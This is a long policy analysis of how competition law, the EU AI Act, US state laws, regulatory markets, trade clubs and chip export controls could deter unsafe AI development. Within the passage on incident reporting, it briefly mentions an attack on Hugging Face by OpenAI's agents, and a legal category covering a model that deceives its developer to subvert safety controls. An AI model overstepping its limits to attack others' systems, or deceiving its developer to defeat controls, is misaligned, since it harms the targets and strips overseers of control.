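Competition law limits how far developers can go in policing one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, as illegal without examining their effects. For most others, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a pact to slow AI development could fall into the first group, in which case a safety justification probably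 wouldn't make it legal.

The risk therefore varies with what the developers agree to do:

| Conduct | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical details of threats | Low risk if companies leave out prices, output and business plans |
| Joint safety research | Courts weigh benefits against harms |
| One company admitting evaluators on its own | No agreement between competitors |
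| Joint limits on computing power, training or releases | Possibly illegal whatever the reason |
| Joint refusal to deal with a careless developer | Possibly illegal, above all if the group controls something its rivals need |

A good motive offers limited protection under antitrust law. An engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding argued before the US Supreme Court in 1978 that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

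Joint punishment has an older precedent. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers ran its own tribunals and organised boycotts of shops that sold copied designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, even though its aim was to stop what it considered theft. Expelling a member from an association is legally safer. The court held in 1985 that expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that businesses need to compete. But expulsion from a safety body deters a careless developer only if membership is very valuable, which is also when the legal risk is greatest. This helps explain why industry associations so often rely on embarrassing members instead.

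Amodei acknowledged the problem and wrote that some coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies objected that a waiver could strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request for a waiver as a ruse.

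Enforcers were sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The department can review a proposed collaboration in advance and say whether it intends to bring a challenge. In 2014 the department and the FTC published a statement reassuring companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. But neither that statement nor Woodward's offer settles whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI.

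General guidance was also missing. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement early in 2026, but AI Central reported that summer that they had not issued one.

A narrower exemption was already before Congress. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 to protect AI companies that share information about threats. The bill would strengthen legal protection for the kind of cooperation that already carries the least risk, but it would not cover a joint slowdown.

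Even a friendly government cannot fully protect the companies, because private parties can sue under the same law. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs filed an antitrust action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis that Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT-5.6, argues that the public evidence points to coordination but does not prove an unlawful cartel, and that the plaintiffs would struggle to show that consumers had already been harmed. Even a weak case can discourage executives from discussing a slowdown with their rivals.

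In November, it was still an open question whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put that question to contributors in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

European law is stricter in its wording but includes an exception. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. Companies can defend such an agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. They normally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets these conditions, and they risk a fine if they are wrong.

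Two European cases suggest which agreements between AI developers competition law might allow. In 1999 the European Commission allowed manufacturers with most of the washing-machine market to stop selling their least efficient models together, because the energy savings outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A joint slowdown in AI would set a minimum standard of quality, as the first agreement did, but it would also limit technical progress, as the second did.

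## Do national and regional laws make unsafe development costly?

A government can fine a careless developer without any agreement among competing developers, which avoids the antitrust problem. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois cover the companies that train the most capable models, or soon will. The maximum European fine is large enough to deter a big developer that expects to pay it. The American penalties are far too small for that, but they give developers some reason to publish safety plans and follow them.

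Each jurisdiction resembles a local institution in Vasconcelos and colleagues' 2013 model, except that taxpayers rather than volunteers fund its regulator. New York also makes large developers pay a share of its regulator's costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Because the payment is compulsory, no developer can leave the bill to its rivals.

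Governments can still free-ride on one another. If Illinois spends money and political capital to make a Californian company safer, people everywhere benefit, and other governments have less reason to do the same.

### When a fine deters

Suppose a developer saves an amount S by neglecting safety, and would pay a fine F with probability p. If it cares only about money, the fine deters it when

p × F > S.

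S includes the money the developer makes by releasing a model early, as well as the cost of the safety work it skips.

The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the cap is €600 million. A fine of that size would deter the developer from neglecting safety to save €100 million if the chance of paying it were above one in six.

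California can impose up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a euro is worth about a dollar, New York would have to catch the developer in 34 violations, and win the maximum penalty each time, to take back the €100 million. California would need 100. For a single penalty, the required probabilities are:

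| Amount saved | Fine of €600 million | Penalty of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | 0.3% | 67% |
| €100 million | 17% | Cannot deter |
| €500 million | 83% | Cannot deter |
| €1 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |

Even the European fine fails in the last row. A developer might save that much by releasing an important model a few months before its safety tests are finished, so the fine is weakest against the haste that a race encourages.

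These figures also assume that regulators impose the maximum fine. If the usual fine were a tenth of that, or €60 million, the regulator could catch every offender and still not deter a saving of €100 million. Slow enforcement also weakens deterrence. A developer that saves €100 million a year for three years before paying a single €600 million fine has saved €300 million, so the required probability rises from 17% to 50%.

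Losing access to a market could cost more than the fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, can now restrict access to a model. If the hypothetical developer makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, a three-month ban would cost it €1 billion in revenue. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could do more damage than a fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

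### What the four laws require

| Law | Start | Main safety duty on the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement against model providers from 2 August 2026 | Address risks of large-scale harm | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million, then $3 million |
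| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish and follow a safety framework, with yearly outside audits | $1 million, then $3 million |

*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models and order changes. A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply, but those that don't sign it must still obey the law. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code but Meta has not.

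The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set asked about security, independent testing and how companies monitor models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself. The Office appears not to have fined any model provider as of early December.

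The three American laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they handle catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

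California appears to have brought no case under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. New York has been preparing to enforce its own law, the RAISE Act. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the state announced the first full-time hire for its new AI office in September, though staff from other departments were already working on the law. By late November, the state had opened a registration portal and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

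Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury, and a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents caused no reported deaths or injuries, so a similar attack might not have to be reported unless the agents' conduct met the test for deception.

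### Promises, audits and standards

None of these laws requires developers to spend a set amount on safety. The AI Act comes closest to setting a safety standard, because providers of the most advanced models must address the risks and the AI Office can order them to do more. The American laws largely let each developer set its own standard, but require it to describe its thresholds and precautions and stick to them.

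This resembles the model of voluntary commitments by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, in which developers were penalized only for breaking their promises. The state laws require large developers to make a promise but let them choose a weak one. A company that promises to cancel a release after a bad test result risks a penalty if it releases the model anyway, while one that promises only an executive review of the result can hold the review and then release the model. A developer can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

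Illinois's audits address only part of this problem. An auditor who checks compliance can find that a company has broken its commitments but has no reason to object if those commitments are weak. The outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was ineffective and may have had a similar weakness. But Illinois can penalise a company that fails to comply, which the chemical industry's auditors could not do.

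Disclosure may help customers and others impose larger costs than the state can. A customer might cancel a contract worth far more than $3 million after reading a troubling safety report. California and New York also require large developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which could reveal a secret race before a company releases anything. However, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill as introduced in January, keeps those summaries confidential and includes only anonymised, combined information about incidents in the state's annual reports. The regulator might learn that a developer was racing, but the developer's rivals would not, so they would gain little of the reassurance that makes mutual restraint possible.

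### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* says the companies endorsed a federal vision that favours self-regulation over government oversight.

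The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. The penalty F in the deterrence condition is therefore zero apart from any damage to a company's reputation, and better detection can't make up for that. A developer could make part of the accord enforceable by writing its promises into the safety framework that state law requires. From January 2027, New York could then penalise the developer for breaking them.

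### Getting caught and getting fined

The probability p is the chance that a regulator both discovers that a developer has neglected safety and imposes the fine. If the chance of discovery is 50% and the chance of a fine after discovery is 40%, p is 20%, just enough for the €600 million fine to deter a developer from saving €100 million. If political pressure halves the chance of a fine after discovery, p falls to 10% and the fine no longer deters the developer.

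The Commission already faces political pressure over its fines. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate competition law for digital markets, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for firm enforcement, argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would set expectations for years. If developers learn early that the Commission rarely imposes large fines, the maximum fine will have little effect on their decisions.

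The chance that a violation is discovered depends partly on insiders. The AI Office has a secure inbox through which engineers, contractors and other insiders can report a developer anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain about that company, though they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on. California prohibits retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue employers who retaliate. These measures may deter violations more than higher maximum penalties would, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory skipped a test.

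### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

Governments may lack the expertise to find violations in new kinds of AI systems. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and every developer must use one. Competition among them is meant to produce better ways to detect unsafe behaviour. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay these regulators.

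The model extends the short race between developers that Han and colleagues studied. A high-quality regulator spends 1 unit more than a low-quality one and has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe developer, while a low-quality regulator catches none. Getting caught slows an unsafe developer to half the speed of a safe one. Developers know which kind of regulator they face before they decide whether to be safe.

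The government has 1.2 to pay a regulator for each developer it oversees. It can pay this as a bounty when the regulator catches an unsafe developer. Or it can pay every regulator by default and take the money back from those that miss one, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive. If developers behave safely only under a high-quality regulator, the regulators earn:

| Payment | High-quality regulator | Low-quality regulator |
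|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

A good regulator deters every developer, so under a bounty it has nobody to catch and can't recover its costs. Regulators then stop investing, and developers no longer act safely. Under a vigilant incentive, a good regulator keeps its payment because its developers behave well. The payment has to be larger than the extra cost of high-quality work, which is 1 in this example.

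The simulations fit this reasoning. At intermediate levels of risk, where all developers would be better off if they all acted safely, bounties had almost no effect. Vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest in quality, but some became complacent over time and unsafe behaviour returned.

A government regulator with the same 60% detection rate did better in this region and deterred all unsafe behaviour. Bova and colleagues still prefer a regulatory market when nobody knows the level of risk, because a government regulator also punished developers when the risk was too low to justify it. Private regulators mostly gave up in those cases, since they couldn't deter the developers and lost money by trying. But Bova and colleagues find that over-regulation matters much less when an AI disaster would greatly harm outsiders. A regulatory market therefore loses most of its main advantage over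 direct regulation when the risks are catastrophic.

The vigilant design also requires the government to discover what private regulators missed, because otherwise it can't take the money back. Bova and colleagues also expect developers to pay more to regulators that judge them favourably. Illinois faces this problem because developers will hire their own auditors. The state requires auditors to have proper expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Illinois could come closer to a vigilant incentive by making auditors repay their fees if a later investigation finds a violation they should have caught.

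### How a patchwork can fail

A developer cannot escape these laws by moving to another state. New York's law applies to any model developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a company would have to give up its New York customers as well as its offices to avoid it. Similarly, the hypothetical developer would be unlikely to give up €4 billion of European sales to save €100 million on safety.

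Smaller companies might leave. The maximum fine is at least €15 million, which is 30% of annual turnover for a company with sales of €50 million, and understanding several sets of rules costs a small company as much as a large one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, warned in December 2026 that inconsistent rules could lead some services to withdraw from certain states. Schruers has an interest in uniform rules. But the state laws already exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from their most demanding duties, which leaves a gap if such a company trains a dangerous model.

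Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove the local sanctions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and put some states' broadband funding at risk. In March 2026 a White House plan proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). None of these measures overrode the frontier safety laws by statute.

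Pressure can weaken a state law even without federal pre-emption. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A federal law could also be stronger than the state laws it replaced. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that, in return, large developers would face audits every six months by licensed private bodies and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 100 days could cost the hypothetical developer everything it saved. But those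 duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and in the meantime states could not respond to new dangers.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan began rewriting a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's agreement. The new version would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Federal law would then set a minimum standard that states could exceed. The bill had not passed by the beginning of December.

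### How stricter rules can spread

A large market's rules can change products sold elsewhere. Training a separate, safer model for European users alone would be expensive. If European law instead leads a developer to make its main model harder to misuse, customers in other countries may get the same protection even if their governments do nothing. Precautions that a developer can easily switch off outside Europe, such as warning labels, are less likely to spread.

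Legislators also copy one another, which can weaken or strengthen rules. New York cut its maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, bringing them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois then added the audits that New York and California had dropped from their bills. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported. A developer that already pays for outside testing has a reason to want its rivals to do the same.

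As introduced in February, a separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would let developers meet its safety requirements by agreeing to follow the EU's. In exchange, they would not be liable for critical harms unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly. Victims in Illinois would therefore lose some of their power to make careless developers pay.

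Strict national or regional laws can influence a developer only if it wants to sell in the market they cover. A developer with no customers or assets in Europe has little to fear from a European fine, so governments would need another penalty, such as a trade restriction, to influence it.

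## Can a club make it costly to stay outside?

A club of countries can penalise a careless outsider if the outsider depends on something the members control, such as their markets or advanced computer chips. Economists' simulations suggest that trade penalties could bring nearly every country into a climate agreement, as long as its requirements are modest. This would be harder for an AI club, because China, one of the countries it would most need, is large enough to retaliate and to lead a club of its own.

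### Why open treaties stay small or shallow

No government can make another sign a treaty, and if the treaty produces a public good, countries that refuse to sign still enjoy it. Scott Barrett found that such treaties tend either to attract few members or to require little of them. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the small coalition paradox and explains it with a model of identical countries.

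A simple example has the same structure as his model. Ten countries can cut their emissions. Each unit of cuts benefits every country by 1, wherever it happens, and a country that makes k units of cuts pays k²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit, because a second would cost it more than 1. Treaty members choose what is best for them jointly, so if m countries join, each makes m units. If one leaves, the others reduce their cuts to m − 1 units each. A member's payoffs are then:

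| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A treaty of all ten countries gives each a payoff of 50, compared with 9.5 if they all act alone. But any member could get 81.5 by leaving. Only treaties of two or three countries last. If the countries form five pairs, they make a fifth of the cuts that would be best for all of them.

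A treaty can keep all ten members by requiring less of each. Suppose each member promises k units and the others keep their promises even if one leaves. The country that leaves gains (k − 1)²/2, which is 0.5 when k is 2, 8 when k is 5 and 40.5 when k is 10. Raising k from 5 to 10 therefore makes the gain from leaving, and the penalty needed to prevent it, about five times as large.

A climate agreement can't keep the benefits of a cooler climate from outsiders the way a golf club excludes people who don't pay. Its members have to withhold something else that they can deny outsiders at little cost to themselves. Nordhaus proposes access to their markets.

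### A tariff on everything

In Nordhaus's climate club, members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He prefers this to taxing the carbon in each product, because most emissions come from things that never cross a border. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so taxing the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

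He calculates what the United States would gain or lose by joining a club of the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Much of the advantage of joining comes from the $36.7 billion the United States would gain by taxing the remaining outsiders, and that gain would shrink as they joined. Escaping the other members' tariffs is worth only $15.6 billion. But even without the $36.7 billion, joining would leave the United States $7.4 billion better off than staying out.

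Nordhaus then simulated 15 countries and regions at four carbon prices, with tariffs from zero to 10%:

| Carbon price per tonne | Emission cut if all join | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2% or more brings in every region |
| $25 | 18% | 2% or more brings in every region |
| $50 | 36% | 5% or more secures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% doesn't bring in every region |

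Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which had no penalties for staying out. In every simulation, they all ended up acting alone.

The club fails at $100 because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from the tariff stays the same. Most countries then prefer to pay the tariff. At medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50. By the same logic, a modest penalty might persuade a country to require safety tests for AI models but not to make its developers pause for a year.

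Nordhaus did not model a climate catastrophe that begins at a certain level of emissions. He warns that with such a threshold, many different combinations of countries could keep emissions below it, and an agreement might survive one country leaving but not several joining and leaving. If AI safety also has a threshold, his results may make a club look more stable than it would be.

### When outsiders retaliate

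The simulations also assume that outsiders don't answer with tariffs of their own. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, instead let outsiders retaliate with whatever taxes on trade serve them best. In their model, a few founders form the club, and other countries join if the cost of a higher carbon price is smaller than the harm from the club's penalties. They looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would join:

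| Founders | Highest carbon price per tonne | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The best possible global carbon price would cut emissions by 41%, so the club achieves between a third and two thirds of that despite the threat of retaliation. The result depends on which countries found the club. If the EU and the United States start it, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, because they trade heavily with the founders. Each new member adds its own penalties, which puts more pressure on the countries still outside. China joins in the fifth round and India in the sixth.

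The penalties in this model are probably much larger than Nordhaus's because members choose the taxes that benefit them most at the outsiders' expense. The textbook rule is that such a tax is roughly one divided by the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly trade responds to prices. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate an average elasticity of 5.9, which implies a tax of about 17%. This is only a rough guide, since the actual taxes vary by country and industry. Nobody pays these taxes if every country joins, but both sides keep paying them if one large country holds out.

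Members also need to trade with the countries they want to influence. If the countries that favour the policy trade mostly with one another, their club has little trade to withhold from outsiders. *Effective climate clubs require ambition, leverage and insulation* criticises earlier work for overlooking how countries' preferences on climate policy relate to their existing trade.

If a club penalises only outsiders, a country could join to escape the tariff and then do nothing. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) therefore proposes tariffs on members that break their commitments as well, with lower rates for developing countries with low emissions. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme illustrates this risk, because dirtier companies were more likely to join and none was ever expelled.

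### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used trade restrictions to protect a global public good, the ozone layer. It limits chemicals that destroy ozone, including the CFCs once used in refrigerators and spray cans. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty. Later they also had to stop exporting CFCs to those countries and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country could escape these restrictions without joining if it showed that it obeyed the treaty's limits.

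Every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009. Barrett reviewed existing treaties and found very few that had made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have anyway. According to Nordhaus, those that succeeded had penalties like these trade restrictions.

But the Protocol had other advantages. China and India joined only after richer countries had agreed in 1990 to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the United States expected the health benefits to far exceed its costs. The treaty therefore resembles Nordhaus's club at a low carbon price, where a small penalty is enough. AI developers have no safe substitute ready to replace a dangerous model.

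### Europe's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border charge, which took full legal effect in January 2026, resembles a club tariff but is narrower. A club tariff would apply to everything a country sold to members, whereas the EU charges importers only for the emissions from making certain goods, such as steel, cement and fertiliser, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad. The EU is phasing in the payments over several years. If a country sells a tenth of its steel to Europe, the charge applies only to that tenth, so the country could send Europe its cleanest steel and sell the rest elsewhere.

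Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that carbon border taxes do little on their own. In their model, even well-designed ones cut global emissions by only an extra 1.3%, or 3.4% of what full cooperation could add. One reason is that industries that trade little of their output produce more than 80% of the world's emissions from production. Border taxes also reduce demand for fossil fuels, so fuel prices fall and countries without carbon taxes burn more. The taxes in the model depend on average emissions in each country and industry, so a factory gains nothing by becoming cleaner than others in its country and industry. The EU charge can take account of a factory's own emissions, so it may work somewhat better.

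Trading partners have responded in different ways. In 2025 Turkey passed a climate law that provided for a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium. Britain plans its own border charge. These governments also had other reasons to act, so it is unclear how much the EU influenced them. Russia instead brought a complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2025, and the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes China and India, condemned such charges.

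Large partners also bargained over the rules. In August 2025 the EU promised the United States to look for more flexibility in applying the charge. In a trade deal concluded in January 2026, the EU promised India any flexibility it gave to others. An AI club would face the same pressure. If the most powerful countries could negotiate exemptions, the penalty would be weakest against the countries whose developers matter most.

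### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Any country could join, but a small group might have to start it. To be certified, a country would have to license the developers of advanced models, the models themselves and large data centres. They suggest, for example, covering models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

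Members could trade freely in AI products and the chips needed to make them. They would ban goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries. Poorer members could save the cost of building an expert agency by asking the organisation to monitor companies for them.

The organisation would check whether each government had adopted the rules and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues borrow this method from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. In aviation, a UN agency audits countries' safety oversight but leaves penalties to governments. The US aviation regulator, for example, can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's oversight falls short of the agency's standards.

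Governments might still leave enforcement to one another. A member could be tempted to keep buying cheap AI from an uncertified country while others stopped. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification, so a member that didn't enforce them would lose its own access. This addresses second-order free-riding (leaving others to do the punishing) in the same way as a punishment pool that fines people who don't pay into it.

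They acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch. It could also unravel if an important market left, because the remaining members would have less to offer one another and less to withhold from outsiders.

Customs officers would struggle to enforce the ban. They can identify an airline from its paperwork, but they can't tell by looking at a car whether an uncertified AI model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their case is stronger for AI services sold openly under a company's name, since a government can block those or fine the seller.

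Governments might also distrust the auditors. The great powers share an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge more. Some might also use inspections to learn rivals' secrets. Trager and colleagues therefore propose that domestic regulators, rather than foreign inspectors, deal directly with the leading companies. They also suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries.

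The United States would not qualify under the proposed licensing rules, because it has no federal licensing system for advanced models and the White House accord is voluntary. Other members would have to either ban products that relied on American AI, which would be very expensive for them, or certify a country that hadn't met the standard.

### Withholding the hardware

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) argues that the United States and its democratic allies should use their lead in AI to make the world safer and richer. He models the plan on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that might otherwise miss out, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting the agreement.

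The allies are in a strong position to do this. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced ones. Each member's own regulator would be the first to check compliance, but governments could also track where the chips went, since a large data centre is easier to find than a copy of a computer program.

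Withholding chips has an advantage over a tariff when one careless developer could harm everyone. A tariff makes an outsider poorer but doesn't make its models safer. Without enough chips, the outsider may be unable to train the most dangerous models, even if it never joins the club. However, it may also cut back on safety work to save its scarce computing power for making its models more capable.

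A club of allies should also be quick to form. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals, notes that small groups such as the G7 can often agree on policy faster because their members already think alike. But a club most needs to change the behaviour of countries that don't already agree with its members.

### What chip controls have achieved

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China. These controls show how well a country can withhold hardware, but they differ from the club penalty O'Keefe proposes because China could not regain access by making its developers safer.

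Companies found ways around the first rules. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a slightly weaker chip for China that stayed within the limits, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model that made it famous. The United States banned exports of that chip to China in 2023. Chips also reached China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

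The export controls still hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Restrictions on chip-making machines, which the Netherlands and Japan joined, have made it harder for China to produce substitute chips in large numbers. But Chinese companies make some of the strongest models that anyone can download.

Hardware controls are therefore more likely to delay a large country than to stop it. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two thirds every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about two years. The delay might give safety researchers time, but a club that wanted to keep the technology from outsiders for longer would have to keep tightening its limits.

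The United States has also changed its policy repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would get chips freely, most countries would face limits, and rivals would be almost shut out. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, recommended keeping some form of tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India and Poland and stronger action against smuggling. It warned that overly strict controls would make American companies lose major foreign markets.

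In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A penalty can't enforce safety rules if outsiders can pay to avoid it.

Outsiders must also want what the club offers. CNAS (2025), another American think tank, advised the government to enforce its controls more strictly while helping partners get useful AI applications, so that fewer of them would want to build their own frontier computing capacity. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying some of the chips that Nvidia was still allowed to sell them. A government that wants its companies to use domestic chips anyway has little reason to accept foreign safety rules in exchange for American chips.

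### A rival club

Nordhaus's simulations allow only one club, and in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model the outsiders never form their own. A second club would change the choice for countries that trade with both. Suppose a country sends 40% of its exports to a strict club and 30% to a lax one, it can join only one, and each club charges outsiders a 5% tariff that falls entirely on the exporter. If only the strict club existed, joining it would save the country 2% of its export earnings. If both existed, joining the strict club would still save that 2% but expose the country to tariffs worth 1.5% from the lax one, so before counting the cost of safety rules it would be only 0.5% better off than if it joined the lax club. If the strict club's rules cost the country 1% of its export earnings, it would join the strict club when that was the only one, but the lax club when both existed.

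China could lead such a club. It has a huge market, its own AI developers and a growing chip industry, and many countries already use its free models. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. That organisation might welcome every country and agree on strong safety rules, so it would not have to become a rival club. But if the United States and its allies shut China out of their own club, China would have more reason to turn the organisation into a rival.

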